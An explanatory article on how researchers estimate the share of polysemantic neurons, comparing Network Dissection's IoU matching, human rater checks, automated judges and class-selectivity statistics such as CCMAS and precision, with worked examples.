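# Estimates of what fraction of neural network neurons are polysemantic

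## What a figure for polysemantic neurons counts

A neural network is a chain of numerical operations whose settings are learned in training. Its smallest parts are neurons, each of which outputs one number for a given input. Some neurons respond to a single kind of thing, such as curved lines in a photograph or text in French. Others respond to several unrelated kinds of thing, and researchers call these polysemantic. Their number matters to interpretability, the field that tries to work out what networks compute by examining their parts, because nobody can put a single label on a polysemantic neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Zoom In* that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the connection between them stands for 25 connections, one for each pair of meanings.

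Several research groups have published percentages related to how common polysemantic neurons are. Most of these measure the share of neurons for which a human or machine judge found an acceptable description, which is different from the share that are polysemantic.

### Neurons, channels and layers

A layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a nonlinearity, which is a simple fixed function. One common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Each output number is the activation of one neuron.

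A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so one set of weights produces a grid of activations. *Feature Visualization* (2017) calls the unit at a single position a neuron and the full grid a channel. Studies of how common polysemantic neurons are in these networks count each channel as one neuron.

Transformers, the design behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens; multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each token separately. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, define a neuron as one coordinate of the vector

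m = φ(Wh + b)

where h is the vector that carries a token's information into the MLP layer, W and b are learned weights, and φ is the nonlinearity, which acts on each coordinate separately. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use the same definition and refuse the name to the coordinates of a transformer's other vectors. Their reason is that φ gives the individual coordinates of m a special status. Elsewhere in the model one could rotate the coordinates, adjust the weights to match, and expect the same behaviour, so there is little reason for any one coordinate to mean anything. On this definition the smallest model they studied, with 70 million parameters, has about 12,000 neurons, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, about 524,000. Nobody inspects half a million neurons by hand, which is why the published figures come from samples or from automated judges.

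### One meaning or several

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron is channel 55 of layer 4e in InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Feature Visualization* showed it responding to cats, foxes and cars, and Olah and colleagues later described its inputs as cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Their evidence came from optimised images, which a program makes by starting from random noise and repeatedly altering the picture to raise the neuron's activation. The images for this neuron contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and Olah and colleagues concluded that it was not responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) discussed a similar neuron. They could not entirely rule out a deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but thought it simpler to suppose that the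 network had grouped unrelated things together, so even the standard example is classed as polysemantic partly on a judgement about which explanation is simpler.

Superposition is a hypothesized cause of the polysemanticity that researchers observe. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways polysemanticity could arise without superposition.

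A monosemantic neuron responds to one coherent kind of input over its whole activation range. This is much harder to establish, because it means that nothing else activates the neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found language-model neurons that seemed to qualify. One activates on the word "return" only in code written in the programming language Go, and another activates on French. Proving that the French neuron is monosemantic would require deciding what counts as French and then searching billions of tokens for exceptions. The French neuron does also activate on French names in text that is not French, and many of the code neurons don't activate inside comments. A strict judge could count the French names as a second meaning, though I suspect most people would not.

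### How a neuron can fail a test, and how it can pass

Direct counts of polysemantic neurons are rare and recent. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents its analysis as the first to give each language model feature more than one description, and most methods still assign only one, according to *NeuronScope* (2026). Studies usually give a judge some evidence about each neuron, ask for a description, and count the neurons that receive an acceptable one. This method produced figures such as the 35% that Elhage and colleagues reported for standard transformers.

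Subtracting the share of neurons that pass a test for monosemanticity from 100% doesn't reliably give the polysemantic share. Some neurons may fail for other reasons and some polysemantic neurons may pass, and the test doesn't show how many do either. Suppose that 65% of neurons fail. If 30% of all neurons fail for other reasons and 5% are polysemantic but pass, the polysemantic share is 65 − 30 + 5 = 40%. If those shares are instead 5% and 25%, it is 65 − 5 + 25 = 85%.

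Several things contribute to *a*. A neuron may encode one concept for which people have no word. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* lists this possibility, alongside polysemanticity, as a reason why short explanations are inadequate. An example is a group of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth texture on the other, which helps locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues found these neurons confusing at first but simple once they had the right idea, and they had to coin a name for them, high-low frequency detectors. A hurried rater who saw one in 2019 would probably have failed it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, base a general position on this possibility and propose new words for concepts that machines have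 and people lack. They assume that human and machine concepts differ, so their paper does not help estimate how many neurons this affects.

In other cases people have the concept, but it is missing from the test's vocabulary. Network Dissection, which matches vision neurons to a fixed list of labelled concepts, can only find concepts on that list. Grammatical labels cause the same problem in language models. When Gurnee and colleagues searched for neurons that detect passive verbs, they found one that activated on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some past participles attached to nouns. Another activated on most verbs but not passive ones. Measured against the labels "passive verb" and "verb", both neurons look impure. Each may follow a single rule that grammarians do not use, but the researchers warn that when a neuron activates on more than its label covers,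 as the first one does, it could equally be polysemantic.

Spelling can also mislead a test. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that most neurons flagged by polysemanticity metrics detect a single word form. In the language model GPT-2, 67.3% of the form detectors it identified did not distinguish between a word's senses, and only 0.1% were selective for one sense. For example, a neuron that activates on "bank" for both riverbanks and financial institutions responds to two senses but only one spelling.

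Finally, a neuron may output zero for almost everything in the dataset, leaving the judge with only a few weak activations, which may look like noise. A neuron for Icelandic verse would fail in this way on a collection of English news, however it behaves on other text.

The opposite error, *b*, comes largely from top-activating examples, the inputs on which a neuron's activation is highest. Judges usually see little else. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the 70-million-parameter model that activates on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences, including "prime factors". Yet when they ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations fell on the same two letters in German words beginning "Schönhe". A judge who saw only that list could write a tidy description and call the neuron monosemantic. An earlier vision paper, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep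 Visualization* (2015), reports a unit that responded to flowers although none of its top nine images contained one.

Sampling activations at every level avoids this problem, but it is slow. For *Curve Detectors*, co-author Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, to study one InceptionV1 neuron that appeared to detect curves. The neuron fired in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Strong activations corresponded closely to curves, but weaker ones were harder to interpret. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the neuron's expected activation. *Curve Detectors* attributes much of the rest to noisy images and faint curves that the labeller missed, and concludes that any second function must be rare. That interpretation is reasonable, but it took several further experiments to support, and a survey of thousands of neurons cannot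 examine each one this thoroughly.

### Facets and levels of detail

Even if a study could collect everything that activates a neuron and sort it into clusters, the number of clusters would not give the number of meanings. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish polysemantic neurons from faceted ones, which respond to different things with a shared meaning. A neuron that activates for knives, forks and spoons is faceted because all three are cutlery, while one that activates for dice and poetry is polysemantic. They concede that the distinction is subjective for now, since nobody has said exactly what it takes for two things to share a meaning.

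The terminology is also unsettled. In the glossary of Olah and colleagues, "multifaceted" covers any feature that responds to several different cases, and polysemantic features are one variety. Another is InceptionV1's detector for dog heads in any pose, which combines separate detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads. Researchers wouldn't normally call that neuron polysemantic, but a clustering program could easily split the images that activate it into two groups.

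The count also depends on how broadly concepts are defined. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which is monosemantic at the level of mammals and polysemantic at the level of animal species. The neuron's activations don't determine which level is right. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that looked like an excellent detector of scientific paper titles, with an F1 score above 0.95 out of 1 (F1 combines the share of a detector's hits that are correct with the share of targets it finds). But in raw counts, paper titles explained less than half of its activations. The score was high because the test set contained few examples of the rest, which turned out to be section titles. Whether this neuron has one meaning or two depends on whether "title" is an acceptable concept.

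Automating the decision about which meanings count as distinct shifts the problem to the choice of model. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) used two different text encoders to score how distinct the meanings of 200 vision neurons were, and concluded that distinctness is relative to the scoring model's concepts.

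### Five choices behind every percentage

Anyone who produces a prevalence figure has to choose which neurons to test, which inputs to run, who or what will judge, what to ask the judge, and where to set the cut-off between passing and failing. Dravid and colleagues describe all five choices in their work on vision models, which makes it a convenient example.

One study compared Rosetta Neurons, whose activation patterns recur in independently trained models, with all other neurons. In OpenCLIP, a family of models trained on images with captions, the share judged monosemantic rose with model size among the Rosetta Neurons and fell among the rest, so a figure from either group alone would misdescribe the network. A figure from only some layers can mislead in the same way. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* notes that neurons with unrelated meanings start to appear in InceptionV1 at layer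 4d, well into the network, whereas Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons concentrated in the early layers of language models.

Dravid and colleagues ran 50,000 generated images through each model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. They also tried showing the judge between 2 and 50 images per neuron. One description can easily cover two images, and the judge classified fewer neurons as monosemantic as the number of images increased. The rate began to level off at around 20 images.

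The judge was GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that accepts images. To check its descriptions, the researchers had it predict which of ten unseen pictures would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so its descriptions reflect what activates the neurons, though imperfectly.

They asked whether a single visual feature explained all the images, and their prompt allowed textures and patterns that are hard to name. A high-low frequency detector could pass this generous test but still fail with the raters of Elhage and colleagues, who were looking for a clear hypothesis they could find quickly.

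GPT-5.4 answered yes or no, so the cut-off is implicit in its answers. A neuron with nineteen matching images and one that doesn't match might pass or fail. Studies that give each neuron a numerical score have to choose a cut-off, and a different choice can change the percentage for the same network.

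## Matching vision neurons to labelled concepts: Network Dissection

Dravid and colleagues used a general-purpose AI model as the judge. An older method, from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), instead compares each neuron's activations with images in which people have already outlined and named the contents. Bau, Zhou and colleagues designed it to measure how closely the neurons of convolutional networks match human concepts, not to count polysemantic neurons, and they expected networks to spread some concepts over several neurons. The method still yields a share of neurons that match a concept, but what that share means depends on how the matching works.

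### From an activation map to a label

The method needs many labelled images, so Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one called Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset). Most of its labels mark individual pixels, but scene and texture labels cover a whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. The researchers merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as left and right, and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) reported a total of 1,197 concepts. Most are objects and scenes, and the rest are object parts, materials, textures and colours.

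Every Broden image then goes through the network, and each neuron produces a grid of activations. The method sets a separate threshold T for each neuron, chosen so that the neuron's activation a exceeds it at 0.5% of all grid positions in all images:

P(a > T) = 0.005

If the grid has 13 × 13 = 169 positions, 1,000 images give 169,000 activations per neuron, and the threshold keeps the highest 845. Every neuron therefore counts as active equally often, regardless of how often it fires.

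The grid is much coarser than the image, so the next step enlarges it to the image's size, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation. Pixels at or above the threshold form the neuron's mask, M. The method compares this mask with the region L that carries a given label, using intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in either. Both are summed over all images that have at least one label of the same category as the concept, such as objects or textures. The division comes after the sums, so a neuron gets one score per concept for the whole dataset.

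Suppose the dataset has only three images, all with labelled objects, and one neuron produces these counts:

| Image | Active pixels | Lamp pixels | Active pixels on the lamp | Cat pixels | Active pixels on the cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 10 |

For lamps, the intersection is 3 pixels. The union is 5 + 8 − 3 = 10 pixels in the first image, 20 in the second and 10 in the third, which adds up to 40. The IoU is therefore 3/40 = 0.075. For cats, the intersection is 10 pixels and the union is 5 + 0 + 200 = 205, so the IoU is 10/205 ≈ 0.049.

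Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. The neuron in the example exceeds this threshold for both lamps and cats. In such cases they keep only the label with the highest IoU, so this neuron is labelled a lamp detector, even though ten of its fifteen active pixels are on a cat. The IoU for cats is lower because the cat is large and the active pixels cover only a small part of it.

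### Neurons matched and concepts covered

The best-documented count is for AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers named conv1 to conv5. The researchers' laboratory, MIT CSAIL, published a list of all 256 neurons in a conv5 layer with the best label for each. Of these, 99 neurons (39%) were above the cut-off, covering 61 concepts. The list does not include the network's name, but its web address and the training curves in the 2017 paper suggest that it is an AlexNet trained for about 2.4 million steps to classify photographs into 205 types of scene. The standard version in the paper was trained for 300,000 steps.

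Several neurons can match the same concept, so the number of matched neurons and the number of concepts can change separately. Six of the 99 neurons are labelled "tree" and five "grass", so these eleven neurons add only two to the count of concepts, which Bau and colleagues call unique detectors. On a list from early in the same network's training, MIT CSAIL counted 88 matched neurons, or 34%, and 29 concepts. Of the 88, 38 matched grass, sky, snowy mountains or banded textures. With further training, the number of concepts roughly doubled, but the share of matched neurons changed little. Both figures had settled by about 1.2 million steps, when MIT CSAIL listed 102 matched neurons and 64 concepts.

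In an even earlier snapshot, taken after 1,108 training steps, 166 of the 384 neurons in conv4 (43%) matched a concept, according to MIT CSAIL. That is a higher share than conv5 reached after millions of steps, but the 166 neurons covered only 20 concepts, and many detected grass. A prevalence estimate requires the number of matching neurons, but the papers mostly report the number of unique detectors because the researchers wanted to measure the variety of concepts in a layer.

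This choice also affects how architectures compare. Bau and colleagues counted unique detectors in the last convolutional layer and ranked ResNet first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues later added DenseNet, which came second. But when they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of neurons in the layer, VGG came first. They acknowledge that the raw count may favour large networks. In one experiment, they tripled the width of AlexNet's conv5 to 768 neurons and found many more unique detectors. Widening it further, to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, did not significantly increase the number. If the number of concepts stays level while the layer grows, the number of unique detectors per neuron must fall, regardless of whether the meanings of individual neurons change.

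The number of unique detectors also depended on training. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each focus on one object, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. Networks trained without human labels had fewer still. In one that learned to predict the sound accompanying a video frame, MIT CSAIL matched 48 of the 256 conv5 neurons to 21 concepts, with 37 of the 48 matching textures. In another network trained without labels, it matched 60 neurons but to only 16 concepts. Three AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights had similar counts. Adding batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, lowered the count considerably, although accuracy rose slightly.

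Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, replaced Broden's hand-made labels with a segmentation network, a separate model that marks which pixels belong to which object. This let them use any images and test 1,825 concepts. They also kept the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network trained on scenes, the 512 neurons matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, again with a cut-off of 0.04. This total of 93 concepts doesn't give the share of neurons that matched a concept, since several neurons may match the same one. It also can't be compared directly with AlexNet's 61, because the network, the concepts and the activation threshold all changed.

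The new labels also contain errors. The segmentation network's average IoU was 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts. A neuron that matched an object's true outline perfectly could still get a mediocre score if the labelled outline was wrong.

### Human raters accept more neurons

Bau and colleagues checked their labels for the scene-trained AlexNet against human judgement, using paid online raters. The human descriptions came from an earlier study, in which three people each wrote a short phrase describing the image patches that most activated a neuron. The researchers kept the most common phrase or, when all three differed, the one whose writer was most confident. They then asked raters whether the phrase was valid, and counted the neuron as interpretable if it was.

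For these interpretable neurons, raters next saw fifteen images with the active patches highlighted, together with either the human phrase or the automatic label, without knowing which. They answered yes or no to whether the description fit most of the patches.

| Layer | Neurons people found interpretable | Human phrases accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
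| conv2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

People thus found 76% of conv5 neurons interpretable, about twice the 39% that passed the automatic test in what appears to be a later snapshot of the same network. The gap is similar in conv3, where people found 64% interpretable and MIT CSAIL matched 101 of 384 neurons, or 26%. It is widest in conv1, where MIT CSAIL matched only 13 of 96 neurons, but that comparison is looser because the 13 matches come from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

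Differences in vocabulary explain much of the gap in the early layers. Neurons there respond to simple patterns, which a person can describe with any phrase that fits, such as "horizontal lines". The automatic method has to choose from Broden's list, which contains 47 textures and 11 colours. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that in conv1 these labels suit only a minority of the neurons that people could describe. Raters accepted 26% of the automatic labels for conv1 neurons that detect textures.

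Each rater also saw only fifteen strong examples, whereas IoU takes in every active pixel in the dataset. Zhou and colleagues show a case where the two kinds of evidence conflict. They mixed neurons at random and picked the mixture that best detected heads. Its top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU showed that it was less consistent across the whole dataset. Judging it from the top images alone, as the raters did, would have overstated its consistency.

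The two tests also had different criteria. Raters only had to decide whether a phrase fitted most of the highlighted patches. To score well on IoU, a neuron must also cover a good part of every instance of the concept. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to the legs of wooden stools. A rater could label this neuron "stool legs", but it would miss most chair pixels and score poorly as a chair detector. Zhou and colleagues also note that an enlarged activation map can be a few pixels out of place, which especially lowers the scores of small concepts.

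Sometimes a human label and an automatic label for the same neuron are both defensible. Human annotators called one conv4 neuron a window detector, while its best automatic label was the texture "chequered". Both labels fit a grid of window panes. Neither label is enough to tell whether such a neuron has one meaning or two.

A passing score does not guarantee a good label. Zhou and colleagues report that, for conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for objects but only 39% of those for textures. The raters accepted 96% of the human phrases for textures. Textures make up 36 of the 99 matches on the later list, so more than a third of the headline figure comes from the kind of label that raters rejected most often. However, the 39% probably includes labels with an IoU below 0.04.

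### What rotating the layer shows

With over a thousand labels to choose from, a neuron might match one by luck. Bau and colleagues tested a related claim, reported by Szegedy and colleagues in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), that random combinations of neurons looked as meaningful as individual ones. If that were right, mixing a layer's neurons should leave the number of matches about the same.

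To mix them, the researchers treated the 256 activations of conv5 as a vector f(x) and multiplied it by a random rotation matrix Q. Each entry of the new vector Qf(x) is a weighted sum of all 256 original activations. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it. If the rest of the network computes g(f(x)), then g′(r) = g(Qᵀr) gives the same output from the rotated activations r.

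The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. With partial rotations, the number of concepts detected fell as the researchers rotated the layer further. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on networks trained on scenes and on ImageNet, and interpretability dropped in both. They also retrained the upper layers of a network on rotated activations. Its accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% without the rotation, so a network can use rotated activations about as well as the originals.

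This is good evidence that individual neurons are special, in that training aligns some of them with concepts people have named. Neither chance nor the size of the vocabulary can explain this alignment. But it doesn't show that the aligned neurons have only one meaning, because a neuron that responds to both lamps and cats would still match "lamp" better than a random mixture of neurons would.

MIT CSAIL also dissected a fully rotated conv4 layer, in which each artificial neuron blends the whole layer. Of these 384 mixed neurons, 49 (13%) still passed a test that is supposed to pick out neurons with a clear concept. They covered 17 concepts, and many had the label "grid", with IoUs as high as 0.17. Barely trained neurons pass about as often. MIT CSAIL reports that 55 of 384 conv3 neurons were above the cut-off after only nine training steps, many of them as detectors of chequered patterns,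 compared with 101 after normal training. Some of the matches in any layer probably reflect simple patterns that almost any filter will pick up.

### Is 0.04 too low?

The IoU cut-off of 0.04 looks very lenient. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben, in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), is among the critics who consider it too low. If a neuron's mask and a concept have the same area A and overlap by I, the IoU is I/(2A − I), which reaches 0.04 when I ≈ 0.077A. The neuron therefore passes even though about 92% of its active pixels lie outside the concept.

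Even a neuron that responds only to a large concept can score below the 0.04 cut-off. Suppose the neuron's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels under comparison and sky covers 20%. If every active pixel is on sky, the IoU is 0.005/0.20 = 0.025. The same low score can mean that a neuron mostly responds to other things or that it responds to a small part of one big thing, and raising the cut-off would remove more neurons of both kinds. The 0.04 cut-off is still well above what a mask of that size scattered at random would score, which is an expected IoU of at most about 0.005. Chance scores could be higher in practice, because real images have regular patterns and the method picks the best of many labels.

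A neuron can have a low IoU with a concept and still be good at distinguishing pictures that contain it. Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that neuron 150 in VGG-16 had an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes. They then used its peak activation to separate airplane pictures from other pictures in ImageNet, which the network had not seen in training. The balanced accuracy was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight however rare airplanes are, and later signal-detection studies challenged object detectors on related grounds.

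Bau and colleagues wrote that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but that "relative orderings remain stable". That is enough for comparing networks, which was their purpose, but the share of a single network's neurons that count as interpretable still depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 256 conv5 neurons on the list, 17 (7%) have an IoU of 0.10 or more. Lowering the cut-off to 0.025 would admit about two thirds of the layer.

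The human check suggests that a stricter cut-off would discard many labels that people find reasonable, at least when they look at the strongest examples. If 71% of the labels on 194 conv5 neurons were acceptable, about 138 neurons had a good label, while only 99 reached 0.04. The comparison is rough because the two numbers probably come from different stages of training.

### Second meanings and missing words

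The method keeps only one label per neuron, so no choice of cut-off would turn its results into a count of polysemantic neurons. For example, the 2017 paper describes neuron 759 in layer 4e of GoogLeNet as responding to white ellipsoids and jets. On their project page, Bau and colleagues give this neuron an IoU of 0.144, more than three times the cut-off, and show it among selected examples of interpretable neurons. The paper treats the pairing as a generalisation, and white ellipsoids do resemble the body of a jet. A stricter judge could call the neuron polysemantic, but its IoU would be the same. Later studies used compositional labels, which can join several concepts with "or" and so keep some of the information that a single label discards.

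A tight activation threshold can hide a neuron's other meanings. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the top 0.5% of activations, two neurons looked like detectors of paintings and horses. With a much looser threshold, the best label for both was the colour brown. They preferred the tight threshold because it brings out specific concepts, but it leaves lower activations untested, and a second meaning could show up there.

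The method can also err in the other direction, failing a neuron that responds to a single concept because the vocabulary has no label for it. Broden has no label for the corner of a room, so a neuron that responds perfectly to corners would fail. A neuron whose concept is narrower than any label might fail too. Results can depend heavily on the list of concepts. The segmentation network in the 2020 study recognises objects, parts, materials and colours, but has no labels for textures or whole scenes. Of the 99 matched neurons in AlexNet, 41 had a texture or a scene as their best label, so under the newer vocabulary each of these would need a different match or would fail.

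Open-vocabulary methods don't limit the user to a fixed list of concepts. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng introduced in 2022, uses CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that can score how well any text fits any image. The user supplies a list of words and a set of images, which don't need labels, and CLIP scores every word against every image. The method then records how strongly each image activates a neuron and picks the word whose scores most closely match those activations. The user can add any missing concept, such as "corner of a room", to the list.

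Network Dissection compares pixels, so a neuron must be active in the right place to match a concept. CLIP-Dissect compares whole images, so "airport" could fit a neuron that responds only to airplanes, because the two tend to appear together. It also gives every neuron a best word, however poor the fit, so calculating a percentage of interpretable neurons still requires a cut-off. That cut-off is on a different scale and has no fixed relation to an IoU of 0.04. A larger vocabulary should reduce the number of neurons that fail because the right word is missing, but a neuron with two meanings still receives only the single word that fits best.

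## Selectivity statistics that disagree about the same neurons

The classes an image classifier learns to recognise provide a ready-made list of concepts. Researchers can therefore measure a neuron's class selectivity, or how strongly it prefers one class to the others, without outlining objects or hiring raters. They have several statistics for this, which disagree. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (convolutional networks), applied the main ones to the same neurons. The share of selective neurons in one layer ranged from zero to two thirds, depending on the statistic.

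Their main network was an AlexNet trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through it and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They recorded activations for 233 of the 256 neurons in conv5, 2,738 of the 4,096 in fc6 and 2,239 of the 4,096 in fc7. Layers fc6 and fc7 follow the convolutional layers and are fully connected, so each of their neurons takes input from the whole previous layer and outputs one number per image instead of a grid of numbers. The output layer, fc8, has one neuron for each class.

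### Five ways to score one neuron

Precision uses only the 60 images that activate a neuron most:

precision = (images from the commonest class among the top 60) / 60

Class-conditional mean activity selectivity, or CCMAS, uses every image. If μ_A is the neuron's average activation over images of class A, and μ_¬A is its average over all other images, then

CCMAS = (μ_A − μ_¬A) / (μ_A + μ_¬A)

Gale and colleagues calculated this score for the class with the highest average activation, class A. The score is 0 if all classes activate the neuron equally and 1 if only class A activates it. A score of 0.9 means class A's average is 19 times the average for everything else.

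Localist selectivity is all or nothing. Writing a(x) for the activation on image x, a neuron is localist for class A if

min a(x) over images in A > max a(x) over images outside A

Every image of the class must activate the neuron more than any image outside the class does. Psychologists call neurons that meet this standard grandmother cells, after the idea of a brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Jeffrey Bowers, one of Gale's co-authors, had earlier reported grandmother cells in small networks trained to recall lists of words.

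Recall at perfect precision turns the same idea into a sliding scale. It takes the class of the single most activating image and asks how much of that class beats all outsiders:

recall at perfect precision = (images in A with activation above every image outside A) / (all images in A)

A localist neuron scores 1.

Maximum informedness treats the neuron as a detector with an adjustable threshold. Recall is the share of class A above the threshold, and specificity is the share of other images below it. Then

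informedness = recall + specificity − 1

and the neuron's score is the highest value for any class at any threshold. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1.

A small example shows how far selectivity statistics can diverge. Suppose a neuron's activations are 9, 8, 3 and 0 on four butterfly images, and 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on six other images.

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
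| Precision (top two images) | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| CCMAS | (5 − 0.83) / (5 + 0.83) | 0.71 |
| Maximum informedness (threshold 2) | 3/4 + 5/6 − 1 | 0.58 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 2/4 | 0.50 |
| Localist | 0 is not above 4 | no |

### From two thirds of a layer to none of it

Gale and colleagues found the widest contrast in fc7:

| Test | Neurons passing, of 2,239 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CCMAS above 0.9 | 1,487 | 66.4% |
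| Precision above 0.9 | 14 | 0.6% |
| Localist | 0 | 0% |

The CCMAS figure is so high partly because the score compares a neuron's average activation on one class with its average on the 999 others. Suppose all classes have the same number of images, and a neuron responds equally to 53 classes and never to the rest. For any one of the 53, the neuron's average activation on the other classes is 52/999 of its average on that class. This gives a CCMAS of 0.901, so a neuron could count as highly selective even if it responded to 53 unrelated classes.

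The measurements suggest this happens. The average CCMAS in fc7 was 0.848 for each neuron's best class and 0.831 for its second best. Neuron 0 in that layer scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its most activating images was orangutans, at 14%. The hidden neuron with the highest CCMAS, fc7.31, scored 0.94, but only 11 of its 100 most activating images came from the class that gave it that score. Neuron fc6.582 scored 0.93, with only one of its top 100 images coming from the corresponding class.

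CCMAS is also sensitive to zeros. In constructed examples, Gale and colleagues showed that a neuron activated by only one image gets a perfect score of 1. They also constructed a neuron that responded strongly to every class but slightly more to one, so that all its highest activations came from that class. Its precision was 1.0, but its CCMAS was only 0.06. Across the real neurons, the correlation between the two measures was 0.38, so they don't rank neurons in a similar order.

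Localist selectivity has the opposite weakness, because a single image can change the result. A Monarch butterfly in a photograph labelled "daisy" could disqualify an otherwise perfect Monarch detector. Recall at perfect precision is nearly as fragile, and its highest value for any neuron was 0.08. Gale and colleagues therefore tried a version that allows 5% of images from other classes, and found a similar pattern of low scores.

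The share also depends on the layer. Two thirds of fc7 neurons had a CCMAS above the 0.75 cut-off, but no conv5 neuron did.

Precision has changed meaning since its first use. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) measured it using human raters instead of class labels, in two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained on ImageNet and one on scenes. Raters saw the 60 images that most activated a neuron, cut down to the active region, and named a common theme, which could be anything from "car" to "vertical lines". They then marked the images that did not fit. To catch careless raters, the researchers mixed in three images that the neuron did not respond to. Precision was the share of images that fitted the theme, and about 60% of the neurons in each layer scored above 75%.

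Gale and colleagues still used the top 60 images but accepted only ImageNet classes as themes. The highest precision they list for conv5, over the top 100 images, is 0.77, so probably few neurons in that layer would reach the old cut-off. Counting only classes lowers the score of a neuron that responds to a broader category, such as dogs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues found 15 neurons that detect dogs at the end of the ImageNet network's convolutional layers, but ImageNet has no general dog class, only more than a hundred breeds. A neuron whose top 60 images all show dogs would score 100% with a human rater, but perhaps 5% by ImageNet class if no breed appears more than three times.

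### The Monarch butterfly neuron

Neuron 1199 in layer fc6 appears to detect Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show Monarchs, so its precision is 0.98. Its CCMAS is 0.92. It is clearly an object detector by the standard of Zhou, Khosla and colleagues.

But the network correctly classified 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, and only those 59 are above the top-60 threshold. The other 1,182, or 95%, are mixed in with images of other things. Monarchs appear at every activation level, including 72 that do not activate the neuron at all. If the network recognised Monarchs only by checking whether this neuron exceeded that threshold, it would miss nearly all of them.

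Lowering the threshold includes more butterfly images, but also more images of other things. The threshold that best balances the two gives an informedness of 0.82. At that threshold, Gale and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" of more than 99%. This term usually means the share of images outside the class that exceed the threshold, or one minus the specificity, and their methods section defines it that way. But the figure they report is the share of above-threshold images that come from outside the class. The two measures can be very different when the class is rare.

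### Why a rare class produces so many false alarms

Monarchs make up 1,241 of 721,536 images, or about one in 580. Suppose 90% of the monarch images, or 1,117, exceed a threshold. The table shows how many of the 720,295 non-monarch images would also exceed it at different levels of specificity.

| Specificity | Other images above the threshold | Share of above-threshold images that are not Monarchs |
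|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72,030 | 98.5% |
| 95% | 36,015 | 97.0% |
| 99% | 7,203 | 86.6% |
| 99.9% | 720 | 39.2% |

If a neuron stays below the threshold for 95 of every 100 non-Monarch images, 97% of the images that exceed the threshold would still not be Monarchs. With equal numbers of Monarchs and other images in the dataset, that figure would fall to about 5% for the same neuron and threshold. The false-alarm figure therefore depends on the mix of images as well as the neuron.

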